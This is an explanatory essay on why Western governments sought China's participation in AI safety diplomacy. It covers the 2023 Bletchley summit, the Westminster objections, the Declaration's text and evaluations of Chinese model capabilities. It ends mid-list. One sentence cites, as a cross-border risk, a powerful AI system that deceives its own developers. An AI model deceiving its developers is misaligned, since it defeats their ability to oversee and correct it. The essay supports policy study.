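# Chinese participation in international AI safety initiatives: why Western governments seek it and what limits it

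## China, the West and frontier AI: the background

China has taken part in international work on AI safety since November 2023, when it signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in England. The declaration is a joint statement by governments on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union as participants, including the United States and China. Western governments wanted China there because Chinese companies build some of the world's strongest models. They have been much less willing to let China into the closer work that followed, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, and Beijing has aims that differ from theirs.

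The United States and China signed a promise to cooperate at the Bletchley summit only fifteen days after the US tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. The US Department of Commerce issued the new rules on 17 October 2023. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), Gina Raimondo, the secretary of commerce, defended them as a response to China's use of civilian technology for its military. On the day of the signing, she shared a stage with Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) reports that Wu told the summit all nations have the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took that as a reference to the chip restrictions.

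Washington could consistently fear a Chinese army with better AI and still want Chinese laboratories to avoid accidents. The Commerce Department was worried about weapons, battlefield planning, electronic warfare and surveillance, while the Declaration does not mention armed forces. But the two concerns overlap because AI is dual-use, meaning useful for both civilian and military purposes, and the same chips train chatbots and targeting systems.

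Analysts disagree about whether two rivals can keep those subjects apart. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Henshall that they can, and pointed to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which Washington and Moscow agreed on while they were enemies. The comparison is limited, because that treaty mostly stopped other countries from getting nuclear weapons and left the American and Soviet arsenals alone, while a serious agreement on frontier AI would have to bind the United States and China themselves. Drexel was more doubtful. He described American policy on AI as "something close to economic war", and said that American diplomats complain of China tying shared problems such as climate, space debris and biological risks to its wider contest with the United States. Chinese diplomats would presumably describe the same meetings differently.

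### What governments meant by AI safety

"AI safety" can cover anything from biased hiring software to human extinction. The governments at Bletchley were concerned with two dangers from frontier models. One is deliberate misuse, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon. The other is loss of control, where a system acts against the intentions of the people who built or run it. The signatories were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and added that frontier models might make disinformation worse. They wrote, in the text published by the UK government, that the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic", reasoning in part that nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes the risks hard to predict.

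The Declaration also mentions human rights, privacy, bias and transparency in a passage about AI in general, and China and the West have many disagreements on those subjects. Sihao Huang, an Oxford researcher whom Henshall interviewed, noted that China uses its advanced work on computer vision for surveillance at home, which conflicts with the values in many of the international texts it signs. China and the West can agree more easily on the two frontier dangers, because a criminal with a capable model threatens a hospital in Shanghai as much as one in London, and losing control of a system is a problem under any form of government.

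### Declarations, tests and the ladder of participation

A declaration is a joint political statement that creates no legal duty, so no court or inspector can act on a breach. A treaty binds the states that ratify it. A standard is a technical document that describes an agreed way for engineers to do something, and companies follow it by choice unless a law or a customer requires it. A testing agreement gives an institute access to a company's models and specifies what the institute may do with the results.

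A government could keep to a declaration like the one made at Bletchley and change very little. In it, the governments "resolve" to cooperate, "encourage" developers to be open about their plans, and promise to act on frontier risks "as appropriate". They also recognise that their approaches may differ with national circumstances and laws.

The host of such a summit hopes to get buy-in, meaning a government's willingness to accept a shared statement or rule as its own. Buy-in is weaker than a legal obligation but stronger than attendance. Before the summit, Garfinkel and Heim's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* set out ideas from an expert workshop at GovAI, a British AI governance research organisation. The baseline goal was a shared statement that extreme risks from AI are a global priority. More ambitious goals included commitments from AI companies and new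 international institutions that could evaluate and audit models.

The forms of participation below are ordered from least to most demanding, judged by how much a government has to reveal or give up.

1. Attending. A government sends a minister, who listens and speaks, and it owes nothing afterwards.
2. Signing. It accepts a common text as its own position, without a legal duty.
3. Exchanging information. It tells other governments things they would not otherwise know, such as research findings or news of a serious accident. An agreed line for warnings of that kind is an incident channel.
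4. Joint testing. Its experts examine a model together with another country's experts, and each side learns what the other can do and what it is looking for.
5. Verified limits. It accepts a cap on what it builds or releases and lets others check that it is keeping to it. The checking is called verification.

Countries can cooperate on AI safety without going through every stage. For example, two governments could agree to warn each other of accidents without ever signing a common statement of principles. No governments have yet agreed to verified limits on frontier AI.

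China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day of the summit. On the second day, 2 November 2023, a smaller group met to discuss testing models. The chair's statement in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, but not China or any Chinese company. Western allies have since gone further together. In July 2026 the British and American testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

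### Who acts for each side

In Britain, the Prime Minister's Office took the lead in 2023, and Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, personally defended the invitation to China. The Foreign Office handles relations with Beijing. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Michelle Donelan led at the time, is responsible for AI policy. It also houses the AI Security Institute (AISI), founded as the AI Safety Institute. An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities and studies how to make them safe.

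In the United States the White House sets the policy, and the Commerce Department carries out two parts of it whose aims conflict. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the export controls, which forbid selling certain goods abroad or require a licence, and so decides which chips China may buy. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of Britain's AISI, is part of the department's standards institute, NIST, and tests Chinese models. The Treasury handles much of the economic dialogue with Beijing and administers American limits on investment in Chinese AI companies.

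China's Ministry of Science and Technology sent Wu to Bletchley. The Foreign Ministry, which speaks for China abroad, responded to the chip rules of October 2023 by accusing Washington of violating the principles of competition and a market economy. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, writes the domestic rules for chatbots. The Wire China judged around the time of the summit that Beijing was arguably ahead of other governments in this area, because it had built a set of specific tools while the European Union was attempting one sweeping law.

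These divisions limited what anyone could settle at Bletchley. Raimondo ran the department responsible for export controls. Wu's ministry could offer research, but as a vice-minister of science he had no authority over China's armed forces or its internet regulator. He also had little to offer in return for an easing of the chip rules, even if Washington had been willing to discuss it.

### Forums with and without China

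Much of the early rule-making on AI has happened in groups that China does not belong to. The G7 consists of the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Germany and Italy, and the European Union also takes part. The G7 announced an AI code of conduct on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, has had AI principles since 2019. Garfinkel and Heim expected both bodies, and any meetings called by the United States, to keep excluding China by default.

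China does belong to the United Nations and the G20, the group of large economies. The workshop's participants thought the UN's structure might hinder progress. It has nearly two hundred members with very different stakes in the technology, and five of them hold vetoes in the Security Council. In 2019, however, China joined the rest of the G20 in endorsing non-binding AI principles that drew on text from the OECD, of which it is not a member.

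Trager described the American preference in 2023 as keeping advanced AI for allies, restricting exports to rivals, and coordinating through bodies such as the G7 with a small group of "like-minded" countries, in practice its allies and close partners. He saw a lot of hope in Washington that export controls would be enough to govern the technology, but told Henshall there were "real reasons to question that". How justified his doubt is today depends on how far behind China now is.

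### How far Chinese models trail American ones

In 2023, China appeared to be well behind the West in frontier AI. Jeffrey Ding, who studies China's technology at George Washington University, said that Baidu's ErnieBot still lagged behind ChatGPT and sometimes did worse even in Chinese, though he thought heavy investment could soon change this. Garfinkel and Heim called China the world's third major AI power and expected chip controls only to delay its ability to build high-risk models.

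Most of the careful estimates from 2026 concern open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter them. Closed models stay on the developer's own servers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It scores models on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model then available and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates the index on many random resamplings of the benchmark results and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it wins in at least 5% of them. This test is generous to open-weight models, and the gap grows to six months if their central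 score has to be strictly higher.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why even these figures may be too small. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests, and the leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best models. The figures also compare open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons overlap a good deal, since several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but the first leaves out closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. When Epoch AI compared the countries directly, using models up to December 2025, it found that American developers had made every frontier model since 2023 and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. CAISI tested a newer model, DeepSeek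 V4 Pro, in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

What the models can do in the fields the Bletchley signatories singled out, including cyber, matters more for safety. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports tests of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also tested them in simulated company networks, including one with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. AISI estimates an overall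 lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

AISI warns that its tests cover only cyber and support no conclusions about other abilities. The result therefore cannot be applied to biology, the other field on the Bletchley list. AISI also does not treat the figure as a forecast. In April 2026 two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen, and it did not know whether open-weight developers would repeat them. The gap may have stopped shrinking. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's own cyber index. The two groups use different tests, however, so their results are not directly comparable.

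Other assessments find American and Chinese models near parity. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7% between the two countries' top models, from Stanford University's AI Index. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena. Yet UK AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 significantly below the latest frontier models on cyber capabilities. These findings are compatible, because a few percent on a benchmark can equal several months of progress, and a model that builds attractive web pages may still be mediocre at breaking into networks. The cyber tests are the better guide to the dangers that governments discussed at Bletchley.

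China now has models well beyond those that prompted ministers to meet at the Bletchley summit in 2023. The original GPT-4, the leading model that year, scores about 126 on Epoch AI's index, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores about 152. The expectation that chip controls would delay China without stopping it has held up so far.

The size of the gap also affects what each side wants from talks. Drexel suggested in 2023 that Beijing might press for strict international safety rules if it believed export controls had put American AI out of reach, because such rules would slow the United States. With Chinese models only four to eight months behind, Beijing has little reason to believe that. Western governments, meanwhile, must consider the chance that a cyber capability that alarms them in a closed American model will appear in a Chinese one within a year,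 possibly one that anyone can download, strip of its safeguards and run.

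## Britain's decision to invite China in 2023

Britain's first public plans for its summit did not include China. In June 2023 the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* announced a meeting of "key countries", technology companies and researchers. Sunak said it would be open to "like-minded" countries, which would normally rule China out. Five months later a Chinese vice-minister was on stage at Bletchley Park, after Sunak had argued with much of his own party in favour of including China.

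### How the invitation came about

Britain wanted the summit partly for its own standing. In *How China and the UK are Seeking to Shape the Global AI Discourse*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, Ludovica Meacci and Pia Hüsch note that the European Union and the United States announced joint work on an AI code of conduct that same June, through a council Britain does not belong to. Hosting a summit was one way for Britain to avoid looking like a bystander. They thought the summit arguably duplicated other efforts, and a meeting of allies alone would have looked a lot like another G7, whereas China's attendance would set it apart.

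At the end of August, James Cleverly became the first British foreign secretary to visit China in five years, and said there that isolating it would be a mistake. Within weeks, the public learned that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing, and Conservative MPs demanded a harder line. *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023), an article in the state-owned China Daily, blamed "anti-China forces" in London for worsening the mood.

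Cleverly confirmed the invitation a day later, on 19 September, saying that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI if it excluded "one of the leading nations in AI tech". *China invited to Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (Hughes, 2023) reports that journalists then asked Downing Street whether China now counted as like-minded. Sunak's spokesman replied that China was an authoritarian country and a significant challenge, and that Britain should engage with it only when this served the British public. His reply implied that China did not count as like-minded, so the government had stopped treating like-mindedness as the condition for an invitation.

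Three days later Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, presented the summit to the UN General Assembly as a chance for nations to understand and govern AI together (UN News, *World must pass ‘AI stress test’, UK Deputy PM says, announcing summit*, 2023). The government had already invited China, but Dowden told the Financial Times that it was still "working through" the exact nature of China's participation. He said he was clear about the security implications but did not think meaningful multilateralism was possible without engaging China. In the same interview, Cleverly said that nobody could pretend China would stay out of AI.

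On the morning of 26 October, Dowden told BBC radio that China had accepted the invitation, but that he would wait to see who turned up, according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023). Sunak defended the invitation that day in a speech at the Royal Society, and his predecessor, Liz Truss, published a letter asking him to withdraw it. Sunak then told reporters he could not say "with 100% certainty" that the Chinese would come, according to LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* (2023).

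He had reason to be cautious. The United States had tightened its chip rules nine days earlier. According to *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), from the London foreign affairs think tank Chatham House, Beijing was keeping open the option of withdrawing at the last minute. The day before the summit, China had still not announced who it would send, but Wu Zhaohui attended the next day.

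### The case for inviting China

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak argued that governments had no shared understanding of AI's risks and could not hope to work together without one. He therefore wanted the summit to produce the first international statement on those risks. He also wanted a panel of experts, nominated by the countries and organisations attending, to keep that understanding current. He modelled the panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reports on the state of climate science. Both plans would be worth much less if one of the main developers of AI stayed away. Sunak said there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers.

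Ministers and their supporters gave further reasons over the following weeks. Put together, they make an argument with five premises:

1. The worst risks from frontier AI cross borders.
2. China is one of the leading developers.
3. An understanding without China leaves the danger in place and gives Western companies a reason not to slow down.
4. Taking part can change what Beijing knows and does.
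5. Asking costs little.

The claim about borders is the easiest to defend, because cyber-attacks and engineered pathogens can cross them. A year later, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued for British cooperation with China and added the example of a powerful AI system that deceives its own developers, which no government wants in its armed forces or critical infrastructure.

A good objection came from Matt Clifford, one of the two people Sunak had appointed to prepare the summit. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), given a week after the summit, he told MPs that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China and Western ones did not serve customers inside it, so the companies were in "two separate universes". On that view, a harmful Chinese chatbot is mostly China's problem. But Clifford was talking about who buys the service, and a cyber-attack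 can harm people who are not customers. The separation has also broken down since then, because anyone can now download some of the best Chinese models. Clifford himself described the worry that publishing a powerful model spreads its abilities irreversibly.

China was a leading AI developer in 2023 by number of models. *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance* (2023), in the state-run Global Times, cited a brokerage's count of at least 130 Chinese large language models, 40% of the world's total, against 50% for the United States. The number of models is a poor guide to their quality, however, and Meacci and Hüsch reported that Chinese models were thought to be two to three years behind the best American ones. Chinese models arguably posed no frontier danger yet, but the summit was mainly about future models, and Clifford expected those of 2024 to have had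 10 to 100 times the investment of GPT-4. Recent estimates put Chinese models months behind. Although the methods differ too much for an exact comparison, ministers were right to plan for a China that would catch up.

*Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, a reflection on the summit from Oxford University's Blavatnik School of Government, argues that excluding China from the discussions would have done nothing to slow its AI development. The effect of exclusion on Western companies is harder to document, but a company that a government asks to delay a model for safety tests can argue that its Chinese competitors will not wait.

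Clifford described the same pressure among Western companies. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no significant competitor offering a similar chatbot, and he thought it would face very large commercial pressure to release the next version early. But the argument for including China was weaker in 2023, because OpenAI's strongest competition came from other Western companies, and Western governments could address that without China. They tried to do so with the model-testing agreement they reached at Bletchley, which did not include China. Such an agreement works as long as its members are comfortably ahead, so the argument for including China is stronger now.

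The hope of influencing Beijing rested on weaker evidence. Garfinkel and Heim report that Fynn Heide, a GovAI researcher who follows Chinese AI policy, believed the summit could have a good effect on China. They also note that prominent Chinese academics had signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, said it would be unsafe for China to have one method of making AI safe and the rest of the world another (City A.M., *UK minister: Include China in AI summit for ‘safety of species’*).

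That summer, China had become the first country to regulate generative AI, and Clifford called its legislation much more stringent than anything in the West. But the rules also served Beijing's own purposes. They require AI-generated content to "adhere to core socialist values", and one summit would not change that. Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who supported the invitation but wanted a tougher policy on China, saw a risk that Beijing would find out what everyone else was doing "and then do their own thing".

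A narrower kind of influence remains. Shared research might help a regulator work out how to test whether a model can help plan a biological attack, which rules about political speech do not cover. Clifford thought China was unlikely ever to come under the same testing regime as the West, but hoped their standards might align over time.

On the drawbacks of inviting China, Camrose said the talks would cover safety but not technical advances, which Britain would share only with allies. Garfinkel and Heim listed other drawbacks: some governments and organisations might be less keen to come, there would be more disagreement, and people might not speak freely in front of Chinese officials. They expected side meetings to solve part of this.

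Inviting China made the declaration less specific, though China was probably not the only cause. Clifford told MPs that his team "obviously had to keep the declaration relatively high-level" to find common ground. When the committee's chair asked where agreement had been hardest, Clifford named open-source models, how broadly to define safety, and the concentration of AI in a few countries, all of which Western governments and companies also argue about among themselves.

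### Why 2023 and not later

These reasons would support inviting China in almost any year, but several participants in the GovAI workshop saw reasons to do it at once. They thought the summit might be the only chance to bring China into productive talks, because other intergovernmental forums on AI either excluded China or moved too slowly. They also thought Chinese policy had a "plasticity" that might not last. Once Beijing had its own framework for advanced AI and had made public statements, it would have positions to defend. A government is also more likely to adopt a framework if it sees itself as having helped create it, and China would find that difficult if it joined only at a later meeting.

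One participant opposed inviting China at all, arguing that it could make the summit less productive. Garfinkel and Heim concluded that the right decision depended on how the value of Chinese participation compared with the friction it would bring, and suggested asking the other likely guests for their views.

By November the opportunity was already smaller than the workshop had hoped, because China had new rules on generative AI and its own international programme, the Global AI Governance Initiative. President Xi Jinping had introduced the initiative the day after the United States announced new chip rules. Wu therefore came to Bletchley with a published position. Bletchley also seems not to have been China's only chance to take part, since Clifford already expected it to attend the next summit, in South Korea. But a later invitation could not have let China help write the first text.

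### When a shared statement can matter: an illustration

A simple game shows how agreeing about a danger might change what two rivals do. Each of two powers chooses whether to race ahead with frontier AI or hold back for the sake of safety, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives invented payoffs for one power, and the other faces the same payoffs.

| Own choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
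|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, with no fear of disaster | 4 | 1 |
| Race, believing that a lone racer also faces disaster | 2 | 1 |

Suppose neither side fears a disaster. If the rival holds back, racing earns 4 and holding back earns 3. If the rival races, racing earns 1 and holding back earns 0. Racing earns more either way, so both sides race and get 1 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises do not help, because a side that believes its rival's promise still does better by racing.

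If both sides believe that racing alone also risks disaster, the payoff for doing so falls from 4 to 2. A side whose rival holds back then gets 3 for holding back too and only 2 for racing, so mutual restraint is stable. But mutual racing is also stable, because a side whose rival races still gets 0 for holding back and 1 for racing.

The outcome then depends on trust. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back earns 3p on average and racing earns 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p, so holding back is better only if p is above one half.

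How likely a disaster must seem to remove the temptation to race alone depends on how bad it would be. If a disaster is worth 0 and a lone racer gives it a probability of q, racing alone is worth 4(1 − q). That equals 2 when q is one half, and it drops below 3, the value of mutual restraint, once q passes one quarter. Those are high probabilities, and Sunak called the loss of control of AI "unlikely" in his speech and told people not to lose sleep over it. But 0 is a generous score for a catastrophe. If a disaster counts as minus 100, a probability of just under 1% is enough. A side that is only just deterred, however, would need to be almost certain that its rival would hold back before doing so itself.

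In the game without fear, a joint statement that racing is dangerous changes nothing, because each side does better by racing whatever they have signed. The statement can matter when each side is privately afraid but does not know whether the other is. A side that thinks its rival doubts the danger expects it to race, and so races too. If both publicly name the same danger, each has some reason to raise its estimate of p, perhaps above one half. This is the best argument for what Sunak was trying to do.

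A signature is still weak evidence of a country's intentions. A country that intends to race benefits if its rival holds back, so it would willingly sign a statement that might persuade the rival to do so. Actions that a country that was secretly racing would avoid, such as letting inspectors into a laboratory, are much stronger evidence.

The model leaves out a good deal. Companies build most frontier AI systems, and several of them race against each other inside one country. Each country can also choose a position between racing and holding back, cannot see clearly what the other is doing, and can choose again next year. An accident in one country may also harm the other. Perhaps most importantly, much of the military value of AI lies in being ahead of the enemy, so a country that is behind may value mutual restraint at much less than 3.

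### The objections at Westminster

Truss, prime minister for 49 days in 2022, wrote in a letter that the invitation left her "deeply disturbed". She argued that the Chinese state had used technology to oppress millions and saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". She added that no reasonable person expected China to keep to anything it agreed at such a summit, given its attitude to international law. City A.M.'s *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules* quotes the letter at length.

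Her account of how Beijing uses AI is hard to dispute, but it is less clearly a reason to have kept China away from Bletchley. A government that wants to use AI to control people has strong reason to keep the AI itself under control. Her point is a strong argument against trusting China on privacy or human rights, but a much weaker one against talking to China about systems that nobody can control.

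Truss also pointed to a precedent, the 2020 order by Dowden, then the digital secretary, to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from Britain's 5G networks. She wrote, in a passage printed in full in *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* (2023), that concerns like hers had been a significant factor in that decision and should have informed this one too. The comparison is only partly fair, because Huawei's equipment would have stayed in the telephone network for years, while a delegate attends for two days and can pass on what he hears. The precedent applies better to the testing of AI models, where officials might reveal what Britain knows about dangerous capabilities, and the government did exclude China from that testing.

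The Bletchley Declaration created no legal duty, so it contained very little that China could violate. This made the invitation safer than Truss feared, but also less valuable than Sunak's supporters might have liked.

Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, objected to engaging with China at all. HuffPost UK reported his view that China should stay out because it was not part of the "free world", and that dealing with it "only makes us look weak". He also said that the government's policy smelled of appeasement (Forrest and Devlin, 2023, *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*). It is difficult to measure how weak Britain looked to Beijing, but Chinese commentators treated the invitation as proof that the West could not manage without China, which gives his view some support.

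The spying case made the debate more heated. Police had arrested Christopher Cash, the researcher, and his friend Christopher Berry in March 2023, six months before the arrests became public. Cash denied the allegations from the start, and Berry has also denied wrongdoing. Prosecutors charged both men in April 2024 under the Official Secrets Act 1911. The case ended on 15 September 2025, weeks before the trial was due to start, when the Crown Prosecution Service offered no evidence.

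The Director of Public Prosecutions explained the decision in a letter to four parliamentary committee chairs (Parkinson, 2025). The Act required prosecutors to prove that the information could be useful to an "enemy". After court rulings in a Russian spying case in 2024, prosecutors believed they needed evidence that China had been an active threat to national security at the time. Matthew Collins, the deputy national security adviser and their main witness on this point, would not say so, and noted that successive governments had declined to describe China that way.

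Cash's lawyer said the prosecution had been ill-judged and that a trial would have shown there was no case to answer, according to Garden Court Chambers' *Prosecution drops charges against men accused of spying for China*. Cash has since admitted passing on impressions from private discussions in Westminster but says he did not believe his friend was spying, as Wootton-Cane reports in *Man accused of spying for China says he was used*. Civil Service World's *Probe into China spy trial collapse finds ‘shambolic’ processes in government* covers the findings of a parliamentary committee that later investigated the collapse. The government has accepted that it could communicate better with prosecutors, according to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Government and prosecutors respond to JCNSS report on Cash/Berry spy case*.

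The arrest therefore turned out to be poor evidence for excluding China, though it was reasonable for MPs to worry about it in 2023. The outcome does not clear Beijing of spying in general, since Collins had stated in writing in the same case that Chinese intelligence services conduct large-scale espionage against Britain. Sunak called China an "epoch-defining challenge" and would not call it a threat, although Truss had been preparing to do so. This wording made it easier to invite China to a summit. Successive governments' reluctance to call China a threat later left prosecutors without the witness they needed.

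### Partial attendance

The government compromised by letting China into most of the summit but keeping it out of the session on testing. Clifford said his team decided early on to include China fully in a broad first day and to limit the second day's discussion of testing to like-minded countries. China also joined a parallel meeting of ministers on the second day, although Forrest and Devlin had reported beforehand that it would not be invited.

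In September, the Guardian reported that Sunak was considering barring Chinese officials from half of the summit. Qin An, of the China Society of Police Law, told Global Times that like-minded countries were following the United States in forming a "small circle" of core allies. Shen Yi of Fudan University thought Britain needed China at the summit more than China needed to attend. He thought the summit might lose all significance without China, which could host a more influential one itself.

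Chatham House saw the invitation as less of a contradiction than Sunak's critics did. Britain's 2023 foreign policy review had called China a systemic challenge but left room for "open, constructive and predictable relations". China's presence would also help Britain because several G7 leaders were staying away. Chatham House thought Britain probably also wanted China to join a new international AI research body. It advised Sunak to take a long-term approach, managing the risks carefully while persuading doubters at home and among allies that China's involvement mattered.

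Meacci and Hüsch expected less of the summit, writing in a RUSI commentary that public confidence in it was low and that it was unclear how far Beijing would be able to take part. They thought Britain had to find common ground with countries that did not share its values, but that photographs of ministers shaking hands with technology executives would mean little unless coherent and persistent action followed.

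China stayed in the summit, signed the declaration and agreed to nominate experts for a shared report on the science of AI, which is fairly close to the research body that Chatham House had in mind. In his speech on the second day (*Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023), Sunak recalled that some people had told him not to invite China and others had told him he would never reach an agreement with it. "Both were wrong," he said. He was right about those who had thought an agreement impossible. But Truss had objected that a Chinese signature would be worth nothing, and Sunak could not refute that the day after China signed.

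## What China signed at Bletchley Park, and at later summits

How far Truss was right about the value of China's signature depends partly on how much the Bletchley Declaration required of China and on whether China kept signing when later summits produced more demanding texts.

### Wu Zhaohui's speech

Wu spoke in the opening plenary on Wednesday 1 November 2023, while Raimondo and Donelan listened on the same stage. Donelan told CNBC that Chinese officials' attendance was a "massive" gesture. She compared AI with climate change, where countries that act alone achieve little. According to NBC DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI* (2023), Raimondo said the United States wanted to share more information with other countries and would set up its own AI safety institute.

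Wu also said that China was willing to talk to all sides and help build a global framework for governing AI. RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) reports that he wanted a risk-based testing system for AI and said that AI should always remain "under human control". Coulter, Sandle and James reported for Reuters that he asserted every country's right to develop AI and called for AI technologies to be available to the public "on open source terms".

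Little of this was new. *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, notes that Wu was drawing on Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, which has the same wording on human control and risk levels. Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation at AI safety summit* (2023) reports that the delegation promoted the initiative at the summit, along with three other Chinese programmes on development, security and civilisation, and asked for developing countries to have more say.

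Western ministers could easily accept human control and risk-based testing, but open source was harder. Drexel told Henshall that Wu was defending a practice that benefits China and that some in the West were moving away from because they feared misuse. Open source is also hard to reconcile with Wu's call for human control, because nobody can recall a model once its parameters are public. Wu could have answered that open publication lets outsiders study a model's faults and saves poorer countries from depending on a few American companies. Both views had supporters at Bletchley. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records a debate that covered both the particular safety risk of open-source models and their possible benefits for innovation and transparency.

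### The text of the Declaration

The UK government published the Declaration with a list of "the countries represented" instead of signatures. Sunak said the next day that every nation at the summit had signed, so "signing" meant attending and letting the UK list the country under the text. Officials must have largely settled the wording in advance, since the Declaration came out on the first day. New Zealand, which was not on the original list, joined in October 2024.

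The passage on frontier AI matters most for extreme risks. It was new for Beijing to accept, alongside Washington, that misuse or loss of control could do catastrophic harm, though the worry was less new in China. Xi's initiative had already called for joint action against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI, and some Chinese scientists had gone further. Concordia AI reports that Chinese and Western scientists met that autumn at Ditchley Park in England and warned that AI might pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades. Andrew Yao, one of China's most famous computer scientists, was among the conveners. The British therefore gave China a place to state publicly, with other governments, a concern that people in Beijing were already discussing.

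The governments defined frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and also included narrower AI systems with harmful capabilities. If "today" means November 2023, several Chinese models now easily qualify. The governments wrote that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. In 2023 this applied mainly to American and British laboratories, but it now applies equally to Moonshot and DeepSeek. The Declaration does not assign anyone to check whether developers meet this responsibility.

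The governments also chose mild verbs. They "resolve" four times to cooperate, support research or keep talking, and the word "commit" does not appear in the body of the text. British officials nevertheless wrote in the UK government's summary that the Declaration had "committed countries to further collaborate", which is stronger wording than the Declaration itself uses.

The agenda for action has two parts, a shared scientific understanding of the risks and "respective risk-based policies across our countries". The word "respective" is important because it leaves each government to write its own policy. The Declaration also twice allows for differences in "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and it uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times.

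A draft Chinese standard from October 2023 shows how much room the Declaration leaves. As Concordia AI describes it, companies would check 4,000 items from a model's training data by hand, at least 96% of which would have to pass, and put 1,000 test questions to the model, with a required pass rate of 90%. The standard lists 31 kinds of security problem, including discrimination and content that violates "socialist core values". As a risk-based policy with metrics and testing tools, it fits the Declaration's wording fairly well, but it does not cover frontier risks such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Concordia AI thought Chinese regulators could later apply the same methods to frontier risks, though the Declaration would not oblige them to.

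Other countries wanted this freedom too. The United States was relying on voluntary promises from companies, the European Union was negotiating a broad law, and Britain did not want to legislate soon. Many participants said national rules could work together without being identical. The United States would probably also have refused a stricter text.

The language on development also suited Beijing. The word "inclusive" appears six times, and the governments welcomed policies to help developing countries build their own AI capacity. The Chinese delegation had asked for much the same thing, and the state broadcaster CGTN (2023) described China as taking part "as a developing country". But Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda also attended the summit and had their own reasons to want such language, so it is hard to call it a concession to China in particular.

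Wu got only part of what he had asked for. The Declaration covers human oversight, safety testing and help for developing countries, but does not mention open-source models or an equal right to develop AI. It also does not propose an international institution to govern AI, although Xi's initiative had supported discussing one within the United Nations. The governments said they would work through "existing international fora" without naming any, which China could read as the UN and the Americans as the G7 and the OECD.

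### What the governments left out

The Declaration does not limit what anyone may build or release. It provides for no inspections, and no government has to report anything to another. Participants did discuss stronger measures at the summit. Among the proposals in the UK government's summary are these:

- governments could presume a model dangerous until its developer has shown it to be safe;
- they could test models early in training, and not only around the time of release;
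- AI used in critical infrastructure could need an infallible off-switch;
- companies' voluntary promises could eventually become legal duties.

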